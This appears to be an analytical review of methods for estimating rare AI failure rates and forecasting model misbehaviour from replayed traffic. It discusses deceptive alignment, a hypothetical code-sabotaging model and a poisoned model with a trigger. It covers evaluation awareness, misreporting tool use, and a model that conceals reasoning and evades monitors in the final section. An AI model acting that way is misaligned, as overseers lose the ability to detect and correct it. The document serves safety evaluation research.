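Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero if it never finds a failure. Wu and Hilton point out that getting a nonzero estimate is therefore at least as hard as finding an input that causes a failure, which can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. We can estimate how often a particular output occurs by treating the outputs as random, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

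One proposed method for such cases is activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the bad output. The main version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the model chooses a token, for n random inputs. It splits each record into two parts, one along a chosen direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. This works only if the two parts are independent, but the construction ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

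In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling came out ahead of this method, and both beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reopens that comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error was undefined for an estimate of zero. A developer estimating an unknown probability has no true values to fit to. Without the adjustment, the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens and did far worse than quadratic logit decomposition, which tended to overestimate. (The 2026 paper also fixed a bug in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved its results.)

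The paper adds its own method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common events. The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It keeps roughly the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and changes the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the cut-off. It repeats this with higher cut-offs until the target token is the top choice. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so an event with a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

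Whether splitting is better than quadratic logit decomposition depends on which errors matter. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for each, first with overestimates and underestimates penalised about equally and then with underestimates penalised much more heavily:

| Model | Decomposition, equal penalties | Splitting, equal penalties | Decomposition, underestimates penalised more | Splitting, underestimates penalised more |
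|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting is less biased, but some of its estimates are far too low, and a few of these account for most of the loss in the last column. The method that tends to overestimate is safer for someone trying to rule out a catastrophe, even though it is less accurate overall.

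Neither method is precise for a single token. Across tokens, the typical spread of errors from splitting ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the inputs. The true values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

All this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, inputs made of independently chosen tokens, and single-token failures. Methods that work on activations can also reach activations that no actual text would produce. The 2026 paper presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

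### When there is no tail to extrapolate

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that the evaluation and deployment distributions are identical, so their method forecasts what happens with more queries of the same kind. They note that data from a small trial release could bring the two distributions closer but wouldn't account for changes over time, and that attackers may adapt to the model. If different queries arrive, the line may have a different slope and height, and the original test wouldn't show the change. Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that quite small changes to the queries could have this effect.

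Even when the traffic stays the same, the forecast depends on whether the queries that will eventually cause failures lie on the same curve as test queries that almost do. Refusals seem to meet this condition, since a model that usually refuses still complies occasionally, and some phrasings make compliance more likely.

A forecast from a small test might miss a tendency that appears only on rare inputs. Suppose a model sabotages code half the time on 1 query in 100,000 and almost never on the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of the bad ones. Every query tested will still have some probability of eliciting sabotage, because a language model gives every possible output at least a tiny probability. Suppose this elicitation probability is 10⁻¹² for the top 1-in-100 query and 10⁻¹¹ for the top 1-in-1,000 query. The straight line then forecasts about 3 in a billion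 for the worst query in a million, but the true value is one half. The forecast fails because the line describes how often the model would produce sabotage by chance, and the sabotage on the rare queries has a different cause.

Some accidental dispositions may have a less sharp boundary between inputs that trigger them and inputs that don't. Dubiński and colleagues' poisonous-recipe model gave misaligned answers to the fishing-trip prompt only some of the time, so its elicitation probabilities weren't all near zero or one. If queries distantly related to fishing had raised the probability slightly, a large enough test might have detected the trend. But none of the forecasting or estimation papers tested its method on a model known to misbehave only on a small class of inputs.

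Wu and Hilton discuss a version of this problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only then. They suggest defining an input distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could meet after release, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output on that distribution. This would remove the need to know the real traffic. However, a distribution that wide gives almost no probability to any particular input, so the estimate would have to be extremely low to be reassuring, and accurate at that level. The definition of catastrophe would also have to exclude anything the model could do by accident. Importance sampling would still have to find the trigger. Activation extrapolation might not need to find it, but if the trigger puts the model into a state unlike any in the sample, a distribution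 fitted to the sample may give that state far too little probability.

Jones and colleagues also propose using their method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This could give warning of a failure that gradually becomes more likely, but it would give none for the sabotaging model, because that model's scores would look the same until the first bad query.

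## How much can a rate change when the traffic changes?

Suppose a developer knows a model's failure rate on the evaluation distribution and wants to know its rate on the deployment distribution. Call the two distributions P and Q, and the failure rates on them p and q. Each is the average elicitation probability e(x) over its own distribution, and e(x) is the same in both cases, so

q − p = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] × e(x)

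There are several ways to measure how far Q is from P, and for rare failures they give very different limits on q.

### Bounds on the new rate

The total variation distance δ is the share of traffic that has to change to turn P into Q. In the worst case, every input that becomes more common always fails and every input that becomes less common never does. The gains add up to δ, so

q ≤ p + δ

The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in evaluation. If it never exceeds M, then Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every input. Multiplying both sides by e(x) and adding up gives

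q ≤ M × p

The chi-square divergence χ² is the variance of the density ratio over inputs drawn from P. The density ratio averages 1 on P, which makes q − p the covariance between the ratio and e(x). A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The ratio's standard deviation is √χ², and the variance of e(x) is at most p(1 − p), because e(x) lies between 0 and 1 and averages p. So

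q ≤ p + √(χ² × p(1 − p))

If p = 10⁻⁶ and χ² = 1, the square root is almost exactly 10⁻³, so the failure rate could rise a thousandfold, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) derives the exact worst cases for total variation and chi-square. Its formula for inputs that either always fail or never fail shows that some Q reaches this bound. That Q makes the failing inputs about 1,001 times as common and all other inputs 0.1% less common.

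Such a shift would barely affect the model's average accuracy. Only 0.1% of the traffic has changed, so accuracy can move by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adding 0.1 percentage points to an error rate of 10% makes little difference, but adding it to a failure rate of 1 in a million swamps the original rate. The table shows the largest possible rise in a failure rate for three modest limits on the shift:

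| Failure rate in evaluation | δ = 0.01 | χ² = 0.01 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 times | 4.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 in a million | 10,001 times | 101 times | 2 times |

Only a cap on the density ratio keeps a rare failure rare, but Rényi divergences offer intermediate options. They have an order r and give more weight to large density ratios as r increases. A result in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) implies that if the divergence of order r is at most B, a set of inputs with probability p under P has probability at most (e^B × p)^((r−1)/r) under Q. With e^B = 2 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.4 in 1,000 at order 2, which corresponds to χ² = 1, and about 7 in a million at order 10. As r goes to infinity, the bound approaches 2 in a million, the same as for M = 2.

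The stronger bounds need stronger assumptions. To use M = 2, a developer must be confident that no kind of input on which the model might fail will become more than twice as common. Developers can't establish this from past traffic when the inputs are very rare. A kind of input that occurs once in 10 million messages will appear about once in a log of that length, and one occurrence is too few to estimate how common it is now, let alone how common it will be next year.

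### Reweighting the tests

A developer who knows the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) can estimate q from tests on P by weighting each failure by that ratio. This is importance sampling again, now with test inputs from P and deployment as the target. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this kind of correction lets developers use tests that deliberately favour difficult inputs as evidence about reliability in use.

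The estimate becomes less precise as the weights become more uneven. By a common approximation, n weighted tests are as precise as n/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, so when χ² = 1, half as many unweighted tests would be as precise. But this approximation assumes that the weights are unrelated to the failures. In the worst case above, 300,000 tests drawn from P have a 74% chance of containing none of the failing inputs. The estimate is then zero, although the true rate in deployment is 1 in 1,000. If the tests contain exactly one failing input, the estimate is 1,001/300,000, or about 1 in 300, which is more than three times the true rate.

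If the tests show no failures, the estimate is zero, and the developer has to use the bounds instead. With 300,000 clean tests, p is at most 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. If the density ratio never exceeds 10, q is at most 1 in 10,000. If the developer can only promise that χ² is at most 1, q could be as high as about 1 in 300.

The density ratio usually has to be estimated too. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs and convert its predicted probabilities into ratios. This requires a sample of deployment inputs.

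Reweighting fails when deployment contains inputs that have zero probability in evaluation. Computing the density ratio for such an input would mean dividing by zero, but the developer would never see the error, because no test contains the input and the calculation leaves it out. Suppose 1% of messages after release use a tool that was absent from every test. The true failure rate could then be one percentage point above the weighted estimate, however many tests there were. M and χ² are infinite in this case. The total variation bound still holds, but it allows the failure rate to rise by at least one percentage point.

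### Who chooses the allowed shifts?

Distributionally robust evaluation reports a model's worst performance over a set of distributions that deployment might follow. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the original data, which is the same as capping the density ratio at 1/α. Suppose a model always fails on 1 input in a million and never on the rest. With α = 5%, the worst subpopulation contains all the failing inputs and has a failure rate of 20 in a million.

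Li and colleagues let the evaluator choose which attributes define a subpopulation, such as age, race or prompt length. They train a second model to predict the first model's loss from those attributes, then average the predicted loss over the worst fraction α of a separate sample, correcting for errors in the predictions. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose α can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst-case average loss stays within that limit.

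The worst case depends heavily on both α and the choice of attributes. Li and colleagues criticise earlier work that chose sets of shifts for mathematical convenience, and recommend basing α on knowledge of the application. For a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5% because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Such a reason is harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot. Setting α at 5% assumes that future traffic won't concentrate on less than 5% of today's traffic. A company that sends the same unusual request in every call would violate that assumption for its own traffic. The choice of attributes also excludes some shifts. If the attributes are language and topic, the worst case doesn't cover a new style of prompt within the same language and topic.

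Outsiders can dispute these choices only if the developer publishes them. The developer also has an incentive to choose a small set, since that gives a better result.

Rare failures cause a further problem, because the second model needs examples of failures to learn where failures occur. If the tests produce none, it will predict a rate of about zero everywhere, and the estimated worst case will also be about zero. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subpopulations, reports that its estimates were imprecise because the subgroups were small and the events infrequent. It also describes finding a well-motivated definition of the worst case as a central challenge.

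### Bounds for each stratum

Another approach is to divide the inputs into strata, such as coding questions in Python or medical questions in Spanish, and test each one separately. As in Zhao and colleagues' formula for their cells, the overall failure rate is the average of the strata's rates, weighted by their shares of the traffic, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An upper bound on the worst stratum's rate is therefore also a bound on the overall rate, however often each kind of input occurs.

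Bounding each stratum separately gives a much weaker bound than pooling the tests. Suppose a developer divides 300,000 tests equally among 1,000 strata and sees no failures. If the traffic is also divided equally, the pooled bound is 1 in 100,000. But each stratum has had only 300 tests, so its own bound is about 1 in 100. To establish 1 in 100,000 for every stratum, the developer would need 300 million tests with no failures.

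*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a method for calculating bounds between these two. When all the tests are clean, the method implies with 95% confidence that the 1,000 failure rates add up to no more than about 1 in 100. So the bound of 1 in 100 holds for all strata at once, and only one stratum could have a rate that high. If no stratum ever receives more than 1% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is at most 1% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 10,000.

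This joint result requires every test to be clean. A developer might instead want a bound for each clean stratum that remains valid even if other strata show failures. For all 1,000 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a standard correction requires 99.995% confidence in each, which raises the bound to 3.3 in 100.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how a class of demand with few tests can dominate the bound on the failure rate. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes in proportion to expected use, giving a bound of 1 in 1,000. One class has only six tests because it makes up 0.2% of expected use. If its share rises to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4 in 100. Adding 300 tests to that class lowers the bound to 2.2 in 1,000, and adding 300 to every class preserves the original bound for any change of up to 10 percentage points in a class's share. Adding these tests takes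 little effort for a protection system with a few known classes of demand. But a class that nobody tested adds its entire share of traffic to the bound, since every input in it might fail.

A stratum's bound also assumes the mix of inputs inside it stays the same. A stratum of coding questions could have a low failure rate in testing because the feature that makes the model fail is rare in the test inputs, then have a higher one when that feature becomes common. Grouping inputs by meaning doesn't prevent this. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Dividing the stratum further would help if the developer knew which differences mattered, but each new stratum needs its own 300 tests to reach even a bound of 1 in 100.

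Stratified estimates also need records detailed enough to assign each input to a stratum. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* shows that claims based on coarse operational data can be too optimistic even when they are meant to be conservative.

### Very small strata

Zhao and colleagues use an extreme form of stratification for image and other classifiers, with cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They base the cell size on the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples in the existing data.

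They then estimate each cell's share of traffic by smoothing the observed data points into a continuous density. They estimate the cell's failure rate by sampling points inside it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. This failure rate measures local robustness, which is how reliably the classifier gives the right answer to small variations of an input.

In the two-dimensional example with 62,500 cells, the unweighted average failure rate was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49%. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where many of the data points were. The error on the ordinary test set was higher, at 1.8%, because that set didn't include the many correctly classified points around each test input.

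The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into 250 intervals gives 62,500 cells in two dimensions and about 10²⁴ in ten, and even a small image has hundreds of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues used another neural network to compress images to 8 dimensions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. They then assessed only the cells with the largest shares, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. The estimated failure rate on CIFAR10 was 23.4%, compared with an ordinary test error of 8.5%. They didn't calculate the uncertainty for either dataset, so the estimates have no upper confidence bounds.

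Zhao and colleagues suggest assessing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. The upper bound on the failure rate then can't fall below 1%. Claiming a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 this way would require the assessed cells to cover at least 99.999% of use.

Cells that contain no data pose a different problem, because nobody knows their correct label. Zhao and colleagues choose the label by a vote of the classifier's predictions, which assumes that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. If it is consistently wrong in an empty cell, the vote will choose the wrong label, and the cell will appear to have almost no failures. A rare input-conditional disposition could create such a region.

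*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method and built it into safety arguments for whole robots, with case studies on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Anyone applying it to language models would first have to define a small cell of text. Language models convert text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the distance between embeddings could be used to define a cell, but Zhao warns that two prompts with similar embeddings aren't necessarily the same request.

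### Language models with an uncertain profile

More recent work on language models uses far fewer and larger strata. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the chance that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. They group tasks into domains such as coding and subdomains such as Python, then combine the subdomains' success rates, weighting each by how often the subdomain occurs. The weights can be fixed numbers or probability distributions. The method uses a range of priors, so its result is also a range.

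GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Its success rate on a mixture of the two could fall anywhere between those scores, depending on how much weight each set gets. The weights in the experiments were illustrative and didn't come from real use. The method also assumes that every task starts in a new session, so it doesn't cover agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

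When a subdomain has few tests, its estimate also draws on results from other subdomains in the same domain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a system that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals. On substances with a single hazard statement, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B both had 20 runs without a failure. The upper estimate of the failure rate there was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini, which hadn't failed on other substances either, but 13.7% for Qwen, which had failed on them 30 times out of 70. Using results from other subdomains makes sense when a model that is weak in one subdomain tends to be weak in related ones. If a disposition appears in only one subdomain, good results elsewhere would make the estimate for that subdomain too low.

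Zhao suggests using a set or range of plausible profiles when nobody can defend precise frequencies. Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for such a range. If a log of N inputs contains m from some class, the estimate of that class's share runs from m/(N + s) to (m + s)/(N + s), where the assessor chooses s to set the prior's weight. With s = 2, a class that never appears in a million logged inputs has an estimated share between zero and 2 in a million. This range allows for the limited size of the log, but not for changes in use after the log ends.

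Tunctürk and colleagues had no usage log for their system, so they assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with a single hazard statement, then let that share vary from 5% to 35%. For a version in which three models vote on the answer, this increased the width of the range for the estimated failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so more of the uncertainty came from the test evidence than from the traffic mix. However, both kinds of substance had estimated failure rates below 7%, so moving 15% of requests from one kind to the other could change the overall rate by only about 1 percentage point. If a model failed half the time on one kind of input and never on the other, the same shift could add 7.5 percentage points.

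## How well do tests built from past traffic predict the next release?

A company that runs a chatbot has logs of what its users ask, so it doesn't have to guess the mix of inputs. OpenAI uses its logs to forecast a new model's behaviour by having the model answer old conversations before release. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they tested it on several releases in the GPT-5 series by comparing the forecasts with the rates in real use. The method needs no density ratios or strata because it treats recent traffic as a sample of future traffic.

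### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues test a candidate model on recent traffic from the current model it would replace. They draw user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the candidate write the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on their list. For each kind on the list, including any the audit adds, they fix a written instruction for a grader model. The forecast for each kind is the share of the candidate's replies that the grader flags. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic to measure the forecast's error.

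Here r(X → Y) is the rate when X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and r(X) is the rate in X's own traffic. The method uses r(X → Y) to estimate r(X). The two are equal if X's users produce the same mix of prefixes as Y's did and the simulation runs X exactly as the real product does.

The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine covered forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

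The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The team therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the real rates, but not entirely before the release.

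### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may only want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed the test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, which is a smaller advantage on very few cases. When Williams and colleagues included all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

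Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

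The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web, would nearly disappear. It tripled instead, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

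In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report a median error of 1.5× over all the forecasts and a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates. These figures are less impressive than they sound. The categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, so even a forecast of no change correlates well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and both have a median error of about 1.5×.

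Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison with the no-change forecast, and found no support for the claim that the simulation was better overall (p = 0.66). If graders flag K of N real replies, a forecast p receives the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower scores are better. Missing by a given factor costs more in common categories, in proportion to their frequency. Halving a rate of 300 per 100,000 costs about 100 times as much as halving a rate of 3 per 100,000. A few common categories therefore decided the result. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of what remained. The score is a reasonable choice for comparing forecasts, but it's barely sensitive to rare failures.

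The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about these large changes. But the comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least 1.5× when the rate changes that much. Developers also don't know before release which categories will change.

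The simulation also did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high, but one release is not enough to establish a pattern.

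### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the traffic changed or because the simulation didn't match the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own traffic after release. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

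The first bracket measures errors in the simulated environment by comparing simulated and real replies to the same traffic. The second measures the effect of the change in traffic by comparing old and new prefixes in the same environment. An error in one bracket can partly cancel an error in the other.

The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this.

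OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports this explanation. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was only 1.2×, and most discrepancies were consistent with noise. This checks only the environment. OpenAI did not check its pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the pipeline had changed so much that OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible.

Two published forecasts for harassment show how much such changes can matter. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that graders would flag about 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. In July, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, was 8.6 in 100,000. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the July pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from a change in the measurements.

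The 2.5× figure is encouraging about one kind of change in traffic, the change within ChatGPT over a few months. GPT-5.2's prefixes came from ChatGPT in December and January, and GPT-5.4's came from ChatGPT in March, with the same exclusions. The failures occur at rates of roughly 2 to 300 per 100,000, probably across many kinds of conversation, so an increase in one kind may not change the average failure rate much.

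The rate of a failure tied to a single rare feature could change far more. In the earlier example, when feature F goes from 1 in 10 million inputs to 1 in 1,000, the failure rate rises to 50 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate of calculator hacking. A replay of 700,000 prefixes from before the change would have a 93% chance of containing no F, so the forecast would most likely be zero. Williams and colleagues list new applications, tools, world events and seasons as possible causes of a shift in traffic. They also warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to step changes in what models can do.

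### How fast rates move

Rates also change while the same model stays in service. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the models before GPT-5.4 and found that the typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the categories that varied most did so more between models. They can't attribute all the weekly variation to users, because OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods. A rate from one month may be out of date by the next. They suggest using only the most recent traffic for the replay, although a longer period would be more likely to include seasonal uses.

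Forecasts from much older conversations give some idea of how accuracy changes over a longer period. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three of the newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by 2.44× on average, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly ranked two models on a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

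This is surprisingly good for data that is two to three years old, and it matters to outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's logs. But accuracy differed between categories, which the average doesn't show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than a factor of about 11. Six categories, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, seemed most closely related to agentic use, in which a model works through a long task with tools. On one measure, errors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The size of that gap must depend on the calculation, because the paper also gives an average error of only 3.6× for all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group.

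WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, since WildChat's users chose to make their conversations public and may never have resembled ChatGPT's users. But the forecasts were worst for the kinds of use that have grown since WildChat's collection ended, which is consistent with changes in use causing the errors.

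Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in artificial high-stakes scenarios (rank correlation 0.97). They offer two explanations but are unsure which is right. One is that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that common failures, such as false statements or badly judged refusals, largely determine Petri's overall scores too, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare failures.

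### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Developers often can't rebuild all of them. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could look at the original task record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the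 simulating model had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools in this test, so the judge may share the simulator's blind spots. More convincingly, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, it misbehaved about as often as in the real ones, with the differences just about within the error bars.

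The original record helps the simulator less the more the new model's actions differ from the old model's, as Williams and colleagues point out. New misbehaviour may well start where the two differ. The tests will also miss a disposition that depends on an unusual tool result unless the simulator happens to produce such a result.

OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.5, with a monitor that graded the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly at low severity. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. OpenAI considers these results more informative about internal use than about public use, because the two kinds of traffic differ.

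### Can models recognise the replay?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. A second monitor checked the chain of thought for explicit statements that this was an alignment test. A third checked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's behaviour.

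| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

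Tests for scheming check whether a model covertly pursues its own aims. The 26.8% figure for these tests comes almost entirely from one of 15 data sets, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. In eight of the other data sets, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, yet the classifier labelled nearly every transcript as a test. So a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model couldn't recognise one.

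The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations rarely have these signs because real users wrote them. A model that hides its misbehaviour when it recognises a test would probably treat most replayed conversations as real. This is the method's biggest advantage over artificial tests for finding hidden dispositions, provided those dispositions show up often enough to appear in the sample.

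A model might still be able to distinguish the replay from real use, even though the percentages are similar. The classifier judged each transcript separately and looked for tests in general. A model that looked for the replay's specific flaws might do better. One commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests that models mention being tested when tools return errors or a file changes unexpectedly. The commenter attributes the lower awareness in the simulation to a shortage of such surprises when the tools aren't simulated.

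### Dependence on readable reasoning

The graders for misalignment read the model's chain of thought as well as its answer, which is essential for some categories. For example, "fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model did the same without revealing it in its reasoning, the grader could miss it both before and after release. The forecast could then match the measured rate even though both were too low.

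When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader in their WildChat study, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This suggests that graders can detect many ordinary failures from answers and tool calls alone, but it is less reassuring about deliberate deception.

The problem is more pressing for OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes sabotage a task without the monitors noticing. Astra may well be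 better behaved, and OpenAI has other evidence that it is, but the fall in flags could also come partly from reasoning that reveals less. The number of flags alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

### New and very rare failures

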